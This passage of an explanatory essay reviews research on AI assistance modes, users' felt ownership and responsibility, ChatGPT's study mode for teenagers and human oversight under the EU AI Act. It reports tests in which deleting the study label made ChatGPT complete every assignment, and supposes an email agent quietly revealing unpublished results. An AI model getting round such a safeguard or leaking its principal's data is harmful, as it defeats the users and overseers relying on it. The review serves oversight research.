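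The correlation could arise even if editing had no effect on anyone's confidence. Suppose 100 of 200 respondents know their field well. They rate their confidence at 6 out of 7, and 80 of them usually edit what the AI writes because they can see what is wrong with it. The other 100 know less, rate their confidence at 4, and only 20 usually edit.

Average confidence of people who edit = (80 × 6 + 20 × 4) / 100 = 5.6

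Average confidence of people who accept = (20 × 6 + 80 × 4) / 100 = 4.4

The people who edit are 1.2 points more confident, although nobody in the example became more confident by editing.

The interviews suggest that something like this does happen. One participant in Reza and colleagues' study, who was confident in their own writing and distrusted the AI's, found "a few nitpicks in any paragraph" and felt total ownership. Others turned to AI for things they thought they were bad at. In both cases, people's prior confidence, or lack of it, shaped how they used the assistant.

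The task could also explain the link. A person may edit an AI's analysis of their own client, a subject they understand and care about, but accept its summary of a meeting they didn't attend. People also reported both their behaviour and their confidence in the same survey, so anyone who likes to think of themselves as independent would probably rate themselves highly on both.

Editing may still increase users' confidence. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to edit or accept the assistant's output, then measure their confidence. In the earlier experiments with AI-written postcards and apps, being able to revise the result did not reliably increase people's sense of ownership.

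The press release also says that assistants may better support thinking if they prompt users to test assumptions, compare alternatives and explain their reasoning. The idea is reasonable, and such assistants would resemble the Socratic tutors, but a survey of people using ordinary AI tools doesn't test it.

### Study mode in ChatGPT

Large companies now offer Socratic help in their main products. ChatGPT has study mode, Claude has a learning mode and Gemini has guided learning. Outsiders have tested how easily a student can get round ChatGPT's version.

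According to OpenAI's help page *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, study mode is available on every plan and with every model. A user turns it on by typing "@study" or picking it from a menu. ChatGPT then asks what the user already knows, gives hints, explains in steps and checks understanding, though it may still give a direct answer. The user can turn the mode off by deleting the study label from the message box.

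Other people can sometimes turn on study mode for the user. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can set Study Hours, during which eligible new chats start in study mode. Some schools and universities with an institutional version of ChatGPT can require the mode, which removes the option to choose it. Neither setting applies to custom chatbots or conversations inside a project folder.

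In August 2026, OpenAI put study mode at the centre of a ChatGPT version for 13- to 17-year-olds. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026), ChatGPT switches to this version automatically when users give an age in that range or the system estimates that they are under 18. The teen version added homework reminders, which direct teenagers to study mode when they seem to be looking for a shortcut. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, from October, describes the teen version as the default for accounts identified as under 18 and lists flashcards and more quizzes as additions.

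Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) tested these features before and after the launch. The organisation, which reviews media and technology for families, rates the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s, for reasons well beyond homework. Its testers used one account registered to a 13-year-old and one to a 17-year-old. On each, they asked ChatGPT 40 times to complete an assignment, either a set of problems on Pythagoras' theorem or a piece of history writing.

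| Situation after the launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Study Hours on, age 13 | A pop-up offering "Show me the answer" appeared in 43% of responses |
| User typed "@study", age 17 | The same pop-up appeared in 90% of responses |
| User deleted "@study" during Study Hours | ChatGPT completed every assignment |
| Study mode off | A homework reminder appeared in 91% of runs, and ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments |

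Testers who didn't choose "Show me the answer" usually got real tutoring, and ChatGPT occasionally declined to provide a complete assignment even to testers who did. The mode therefore works for students who want it to, but others can leave it with one deletion per chat, without having to confirm the choice or find a setting.

With study mode off, ChatGPT completed about 80% of the assignments before the launch and 100% afterwards. These results suggest that the reminders did not stop ChatGPT from doing the homework, but they don't show that the reminders caused the increase. The two rounds of testing took place weeks apart, and Common Sense Media acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed in between.

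The tests also show only what ChatGPT does for someone determined to get an answer. They don't measure how many teenagers behave that way. When Kapoor and colleagues gave programming students a similar button, half never pressed it. But those were university students, and a 13-year-old may feel differently about Study Hours imposed by a parent.

### Two meanings of agency

Common Sense Media reports that OpenAI describes the pop-up as giving teenagers agency over how they learn. This is a fair use of the word, but it refers to the choice of assistance mode. A student who picks "Show me the answer" has full agency over that choice and almost none over the algebra. Researchers who measure whether people feel that they produced the result are studying agency over the work itself, in this case the algebra. An assistant can therefore increase one kind of agency by reducing the other, and a promise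 to respect users' agency is ambiguous unless the company specifies which kind.

OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Its section on users under 18 says that a model should not suggest it has personal feelings for such a user or claim to be conscious. OpenAI describes part of the aim as not encouraging emotional dependence. The rules don't address dependence on a chatbot for homework, and a model could follow all of them while writing a student's whole history essay. The homework reminders address that problem more directly, but they leave the decision to the student.

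In repeated tests over many days, ChatGPT never switched accounts registered to adults to the teen version, even when the tester said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged this. A teenager who gives a false age at registration may therefore never see a homework reminder.

### Who took part, and who was counting

The people in these studies were not a cross-section of users. Some of the 18 writers who tried the fake sliders came from the first author's circle of literary writers. Twelve of the 15 people in the *PeerPen* study were aged 19 to 24. Several mental health communities refused to let the researchers recruit there, so the study may have missed the people most opposed to AI in such communities. Baldeo found participants through LinkedIn, online forums, professional networks and direct invitations, and sought people who already used AI in their daily work, according to a passage from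 the paper that AfroTech quotes. Anyone who had given up AI because the results didn't feel like theirs would have been unlikely to take part.

One novelist who is protective of the sentences in their fiction but willing to hand over the writing of their research papers is enough to show that the purpose of a text can change what a person wants to own, but a sample of LinkedIn volunteers, however large, can't show what share of workers feel that way.

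Self-report has a different weakness, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. The people with the fake sliders were honest about feeling in control, and only they could know how they felt, but they were wrong about what the sliders did. A survey that asks people how much they changed an AI's output has the same problem, unless the researchers can also see the drafts.

Companies could see the drafts people write with their assistants, but have published little about whether users feel the work is their own. OpenAI's original launch page for study mode includes praise from students who tested it early, one of whom finally understood a difficult topic after a three-hour session. The 2026 announcement for teenagers mentions "promising gains in student performance" from an early evaluation of such tools, but does not include the size of the gains or the basis for comparison.

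Even detailed figures on uptake would need careful interpretation. Ten million users of study mode, for example, would be less than 1% of the 1.2 billion users OpenAI reports for ChatGPT. A count of chats that began in study mode would combine those of students who asked for it with those of students whose parents had scheduled it, and would include chats in which the student deleted the label before sending the first message. It would be more useful to know how many students stayed in the mode until they had solved the problem, and how many chose "Show me the answer" when they saw that option.

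A company with this many users could also run a randomized experiment, which interviews and surveys can't replace. It could show the "Show me the answer" button immediately to some randomly chosen students, and to others only after they had made an attempt. It could then compare how often each group finished the work themselves, and ask both groups whether the homework felt like theirs and whether they could explain it to a teacher.

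## Whether felt responsibility makes human oversight better

Copying an assistant's answer mainly harms the student who does it, but when a loan officer approves an AI's recommendation without reading the file, any mistake harms the applicant. Many lawmakers and safety researchers therefore want people to supervise AI systems that make or help make such decisions. Users tend to feel more responsible for a result when an assistant leaves more of the work to them, so similar designs might make people better supervisors. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, but rarely all of it in one experiment.

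### What a supervisor needs

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

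These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days before then postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk systems built into products, the law firm VdA gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

Article 14 does not require supervisors to feel responsible. A 2024 philosophical account of oversight by Sarah Sterz and others is more relevant to whether feeling responsible helps. They argue that an effective supervisor needs causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control and intentions that fit the role.

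| Condition | What it means for a loan officer | What felt responsibility could add |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can reject a recommendation, and the rejection counts | Nothing directly |
| Knowledge | Can see the applicant's file and knows where the AI tends to fail | A reason to look, if there is something to look at |
| Self-control | Is not exhausted, distracted or under pressure to approve | Some concentration, but not more hours in the day |
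| Fitting intentions | Wants to prevent unfair refusals, not just clear the queue | Probably the most |

Sterz and colleagues also argue that someone with enough power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and that an effective supervisor is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. But being responsible is different from feeling responsible. A loan officer may feel responsible for a refusal they had no power to prevent, or feel no responsibility for one they could have stopped by opening the file.

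### The argument as a chain

The optimistic argument has three steps: an assistance mode that leaves work to users makes them feel more responsible, people who feel more responsible check more, and people who check more catch more errors.

Even if every step holds, the final effect could be small, because each step passes on only part of the change. Suppose a new mode raises felt responsibility by 0.5 standard deviations. Suppose also that each standard deviation of responsibility raises checking by 0.3, and each standard deviation of checking raises the number of errors caught by 0.4. The mode's effect on errors caught is then

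0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06 standard deviations

and an experiment would need nearly 9,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it. These numbers are invented, but none of them is unusually low for psychology.

A more demanding mode could also reduce errors without making anyone feel more responsible. Someone who has worked through a loan application knows what is in it, and may spot a wrong income figure for that reason alone. Fewer errors would therefore not show that felt responsibility was the cause.

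### Supervising a drone with one option or six

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether having choices makes supervisors feel responsible. Their 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In each video something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound signalled the participant to take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared. In all but one group, a simulated AI had greyed out some of the actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all.

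In the first nine videos, the AI always left the correct action available. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated their moral responsibility on a 7-point scale.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than people in any other group. They also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they had known less. But having two, four or six actions made no detectable difference.

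Faas and colleagues measured how often people chose an action that saved the drone, and how quickly they decided. They did not measure whether people noticed problems, because a sound announced every one. The experiment therefore can't show whether supervisors who feel responsible are more vigilant. The videos also lasted less than seven minutes in total, whereas real supervisors have to stay alert for hours.

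The group that felt least responsible made the best decisions, but this is little evidence against the argument that felt responsibility improves oversight. The result was almost guaranteed, because the only action they could select was the correct one. More surprisingly, people with two actions left did no better than people with six. Perhaps most people given six could already rule out the four worst and were unsure about the same two.

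Some of the gap in responsibility ratings between the groups may come from regret about earlier mistakes rather than from the number of options. People who had a choice had often picked wrongly in earlier videos, while people with one action had normally seen only the final crash. Felt responsibility also seems to have shrunk rather than moved elsewhere. The groups did not differ in how responsible they rated the developer, and only people with one action and people with six differed in how responsible they rated the AI.

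The final video shows how felt responsibility can exceed actual control. Nobody could have saved the drone, but people with several actions to choose from could not have known this. Like the writers with the fake sliders, they had a choice that made no difference. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such pseudo-choices to keep supervisors feeling responsible. For example, an interface could show one sensible action beside one that nobody would pick. The experiment suggests that two options might be enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility.

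### More responsible than with a colleague, less than alone

Two sets of vignette studies, in which people read and reacted to a short scenario, seem to have conflicting results on whether AI makes people feel less responsible.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee and a teammate, either a human or an AI, who had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The scenario did not make clear which of the two was at fault. When participants imagined themselves as the employee, they gave themselves 7 to 10 more points of responsibility out of 100 if the teammate was an AI than if it was a human.

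Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, found that people held a human reviewer less responsible when the AI did more of the work. Their 300 participants read about a legal recommendation that had given too little weight to mitigating information. When the AI only searched and organised documents, participants rated the reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7. When the AI wrote a recommendation that the reviewer could inspect, revise or reject, the rating was 4.44. When the AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors, it was 3.87.

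| | Nyilasy and colleagues | Liu and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | AI teammate with human teammate | More AI involvement with less |
| Person judged | Oneself or another employee | A fictional reviewer |
| Person's task and authority | Same in both versions | Narrower with more AI |
| Human responsibility | Higher with an AI teammate | Lower with more AI |

The findings are compatible because their baselines differ. In Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth study, people rated their own responsibility at about 56 with an AI teammate and 45 with a human one. Suppose they would have rated it at 90 for a decision they made alone, though nobody measured this. Replacing a human teammate with an AI would then raise their responsibility by about 10 points, while adding an AI to a job they used to do alone would lower it by about 34.

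Nyilasy and colleagues also asked participants to judge another employee, and the increase with an AI teammate was about as large as when they judged themselves, or larger, at 9 to 14 points. This makes it less likely that the results differ because people judged themselves in one set of studies and a stranger in the other.

The reviewer's authority probably matters more. A reviewer who mainly looks for procedural errors is unlikely to notice that mitigating information got too little weight, so participants had good reason to hold that reviewer less responsible. Liu and Li acknowledge that their scenarios changed the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and the opportunities to intervene all at once, so they can't say which change lowered the ratings. The drone experiment also suggests that authority matters, since felt responsibility fell only when the supervisor had no real decision left.

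Nyilasy and colleagues think people take on more responsibility when working with an AI than with a human colleague because they see the AI as less autonomous. Their data fit this explanation better than the idea that people see AI as lacking a mind. If they are right, the effect could weaken as people get used to AI agents that plan and act on their own. For example, an employee may feel very responsible for a program that ranks loan applications, but less responsible for one that negotiates with applicants by email.

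Nobody in these studies had made a mistake or had any work to check. The studies show how people assign responsibility after an error, not whether feeling responsible beforehand would have prevented it.

### From feeling responsible to checking

The best evidence that responsibility leads to checking comes from research on accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to someone else. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 2000 study by Linda Skitka and others in which people worked with an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Other indicators, which participants knew to be fully reliable, sometimes contradicted it. People who expected to account for their accuracy or overall performance followed fewer wrong prompts from the aid, and missed fewer problems it had failed to report, than people who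 were accountable only for a tracking task or for nothing.

What people feel responsible for matters as much as how responsible they feel. A reviewer whose manager counts completed files may feel strongly responsible for working quickly. A design that raises a general sense of responsibility could make the reviewer work faster rather than check more.

Accountability is also different from felt responsibility. People may check more because they dread an awkward conversation with a supervisor, even if they don't think the outcome is up to them. Accountability doesn't always improve judgement either. In 1989, Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant information, perhaps because they were trying to take everything into account.

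*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment on responsibility and reliance on AI with 200 people. Participants judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They made an initial judgement, received an AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. For about half the participants, the AI also explained which features of the car had influenced its recommendation. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

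On average, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times in twelve, and from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one 0.6 times. The advice therefore made their answers slightly less accurate on average. This happened even though everyone had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which earlier research had found to reduce reliance on wrong advice.

People who placed more responsibility on the AI made more of these harmful switches, with a correlation of 0.32. The link with helpful switches was weaker and disappeared in the researchers' main analysis. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can lead people to examine the AI's advice less carefully, because they make the AI seem more transparent and therefore more competent and responsible.

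That account goes further than the experiment can support. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how responsible people thought the AI was. Getting an explanation correlated only 0.10 with placing responsibility on the AI, and about the same with harmful switches. With 200 people, correlations that small could easily arise by chance.

Another problem is that participants rated the AI's responsibility after they had finished. One item asked whether the outcome was the AI's "responsibility (contribution)", and someone who had changed four answers to match the AI would be right to say that it had contributed a lot. Harmful switches may therefore have raised the ratings, rather than the other way round. The drone experiment also suggests that people can place more responsibility on the AI without taking less themselves.

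A better test would assign responsibility and evidence separately. Half the participants could learn in advance that they would have to explain their valuations to the seller. Half of each group could also have access to records of recent sales of similar cars, and the software could log whether they opened them. If felt responsibility works by encouraging people to check, it should make them open the records more often, and it should improve accuracy mainly for people who have records to open.

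### From checking to catching errors

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people follow a system without consulting evidence that contradicts it, from a strong form, in which they see the evidence and follow the system anyway. They recount a 1992 experiment in which an automated checklist told pilots in a simulator to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Although the cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. Following the automated checklist would show weak or strong bias depending on whether the pilot had looked at the instruments.

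Feeling more responsible might reduce weak automation bias by getting people to check for themselves. It is less likely to help with strong automation bias, where the person has already checked but trusts the system more than their own judgement. A conscientious supervisor may even defer because they take the outcome seriously.

Suppose an AI is right about 95% of yes-or-no cases and its supervisor about 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

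AI right, supervisor wrong = 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19

AI wrong, supervisor right = 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

When the supervisor and the AI disagree, the AI is therefore right in 0.19 / 0.23, or about 83%, of cases. A supervisor with no other information would make the fewest mistakes by always deferring, but would catch none of the AI's errors. A stronger sense of responsibility wouldn't change this calculation. To do better, the supervisor would need to know which kinds of cases the AI tends to get wrong.

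Learning how a system works does not necessarily make people better at overseeing it. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter in an editor that offered suggestions. Two of every five suggestions contained a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake. Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the editor. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the editor produced its suggestions.

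People given the longer explanation accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors. Rismani and colleagues had expected them to catch more mistakes. The researchers suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. Alternatively, they may have focused on whether a suggestion said the right thing and paid less attention to its grammar.

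The evidence for this result is weak. About 67% of the people who watched the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who watched the long one, which matters because the study tested grammar. The researchers found no sign that native language explained the difference in results, but with only 48 participants, they could easily have missed it. In their eight-person pilot, the difference between the groups was in the opposite direction.

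Participants in both groups reported strong ownership of their letters and strong control over them, so neither feeling can explain why one group let more mistakes through. Most participants also noticed that some suggestions contained errors, which gave them a reason to be careful. The experiment didn't measure felt responsibility separately, but it shows that people can feel in charge of a text and still leave an assistant's mistakes in it.

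The content of supervisors' training may matter in practice. The longer video explained how the editor generated, filtered and customised its suggestions. Article 14 also requires that supervisors can understand a system's limitations, and a lesson on the mistakes the editor tended to make might have had the opposite effect. Rismani and colleagues themselves favour interfaces that indicate the quality of a suggestion or prompt users to reflect.

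Catching more errors doesn't always improve oversight, because a worried supervisor may simply reject more recommendations, both right and wrong. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 loan recommendations and 50 are wrong. A relaxed supervisor rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 19 of the 950 right ones. After a talk about responsibility, the same supervisor rejects 40 wrong ones and 95 right ones. They catch ten more errors but also overturn 76 more correct recommendations. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a study of oversight has to count both.

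### The case for deliberate friction

Jovchevski and colleagues' case for slowing supervisors down rests on a moral argument as well as on error rates. They imagine a radiologist whose AI system classifies a lump in a patient's lung as harmless. The radiologist sees that the lump has irregular edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, both recognised warning signs, but sends the patient home because the system is usually right. The radiologist can give a reason for trusting the system, but not one based on this patient's condition. They argue that this fails the patient morally, because the purpose of requiring a person in such decisions is to have somebody consider the individual case.

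One proposal includes two kinds of friction. A reflection machine asks the supervisor questions, such as whether another interpretation is possible or whether the patient is unusual. This is similar to Socratic mode, except that the questions are about the AI's decision rather than the user's own work. A defeater is a warning that shows why the system might be wrong. It might point to unreliable data or display test results that fit a different diagnosis.

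A defeater helps supervisors who always defer more than an appeal to conscience does, because it gives them information about the particular case. It may also work without changing how responsible they feel. A reflection machine depends more on the supervisor's willingness to think about the question. If it affects the sense of agency at all, it probably affects the supervisor's considered judgement of having decided something rather than the immediate feeling.

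Jovchevski and colleagues accept several limits to their proposal. Friction is unsuitable when a decision has to be made in seconds. Supervisors may learn to click through the questions, as they once clicked through the recommendations, and may ignore all the warnings if there are too many. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest follow-up questions that adapt to the supervisor's answers, but their argument is philosophical and they don't test either tool.

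Jovchevski and colleagues point out that some organisations require extensive justification for departing from a system's recommendation. If a loan officer can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a page to reject it, even a conscientious officer will learn to disagree less often. Matschak and colleagues suggest instead that people who change their initial judgement to follow the AI should have to explain why. Making the two choices equally laborious might improve oversight more than any attempt to raise felt responsibility, and this would be easy to test.

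### Responsibility without power

A supervisor who feels responsible but can't change the outcome can't help the people affected, and may end up taking the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly take the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. She argues that public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors, although the design of the systems had contributed.

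The bank scenarios show how this could happen. Participants held the human employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI, although the scenario contained no evidence that the employee had done anything wrong. The legal scenarios are more encouraging, because participants held the reviewer less responsible when they knew the role was narrow. But those participants had read an honest description of the reviewer's job. After a real failure, the company might say that a qualified person had approved every decision, without mentioning that they had ten seconds for each.

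Matschak and colleagues also suggest showing users a message such as "Final decision authority remains with you." This is a fair reminder, and can support oversight, when users can reject a recommendation and have time to consider it. It would have been close to a lie for a drone supervisor who could only accept the one available action or reject it and leave the problem unsolved. In a workplace like that, the message can set people up to take the blame for decisions they had little control over.

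Elish's argument is a strong objection to raising felt responsibility on its own, but a much weaker one to adding friction, which can come with real power to act. An organisation could check whether its supervisors have that power before trying to make them feel more responsible. For example, it could look at how often they overrule the system, how often those decisions stand, and whether the supervisors who overrule it most get worse performance reviews. If their decisions to overrule never stand, feeling more responsible would only make them more anxious.

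In some cases it may be better to remove the human supervisor. Faas and colleagues found that the AI's restrictions improved decisions only when they left the supervisor no real choice, and they ask whether the law should require human oversight in such cases. The drone experiment can't settle this, because its AI was perfectly accurate until the last video. A real system will sometimes remove the correct action from the options, and then only a person who can still choose that action could help.

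### From authors to supervisors

Most research on felt ownership and responsibility concerns people who write with an assistant. These writers choose the goal, work on one text at a time and usually know the subject, whereas supervisors often inherit the goal, see only the system's conclusions and may have hundreds of them to review in a day. The finding that people feel less responsible when a machine has made all the important choices is the most likely to apply to supervisors, because the drone experiment found something similar among them. There is much less reason to expect a writing mode's effect on ownership to predict whether a supervisor will find a mistake.

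Supervisors may benefit from not feeling that the work is theirs. People tend to overvalue what they make, so a loan officer who helped write a recommendation might defend it when they should reject it. Good oversight probably requires feeling responsible for a decision without being attached to it. A writing experiment that combines feelings of responsibility and ownership in one score can't show which designs raise only responsibility.

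The comparison is even harder with AI agents, which carry out long sequences of actions on a person's behalf. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If the agent sends 40 an hour and she checks each for one minute, she spends 40 minutes of every hour checking and might as well answer many of them herself. If she only looks at monthly totals, she won't notice that the agent has been revealing unpublished results.

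Baum and colleagues therefore argue that much of the oversight has to happen before the agent acts. The person writes down the rules, limits and values that the agent must follow, and the situations in which it must stop and ask. Afterwards, the person inspects what the agent did and revises the rules. The library volunteer, for example, might let an agent correspond with charities as long as it never states a figure without a source and never promises a new service without asking.

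This makes the supervisor an author again, of instructions rather than letters, so findings about assistance modes might carry over better to writing an agent's rules than to checking its output. If an assistant drafted the rules, the volunteer could end up with a sensible-looking list they had barely read. If it instead asked what the library must never promise, it might draw out a condition only the volunteer knew about. But ownership could hinder oversight later, if inspection showed that a rule the volunteer was proud of had caused the trouble. Nobody appears to have tested any of these possibilities.

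Baum and colleagues also think that people who set an agent's rules owe an explanation to those affected by what it does, even when they are not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. That seems fair to the volunteer who wrote the conditions, but much less fair to an employee who inherits an agent that someone else configured. Baum and colleagues distinguish several possible failures. The person may have specified the rules badly, the rules may have lost their meaning when someone translated them for the agent, the agent may have disobeyed them, or the inspection may have missed the problem. Distinguishing these failures would make it harder to blame the nearest person for all of them.

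Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. The agent's supervisor couldn't meet Sterz's condition of knowledge either, however responsible they felt.
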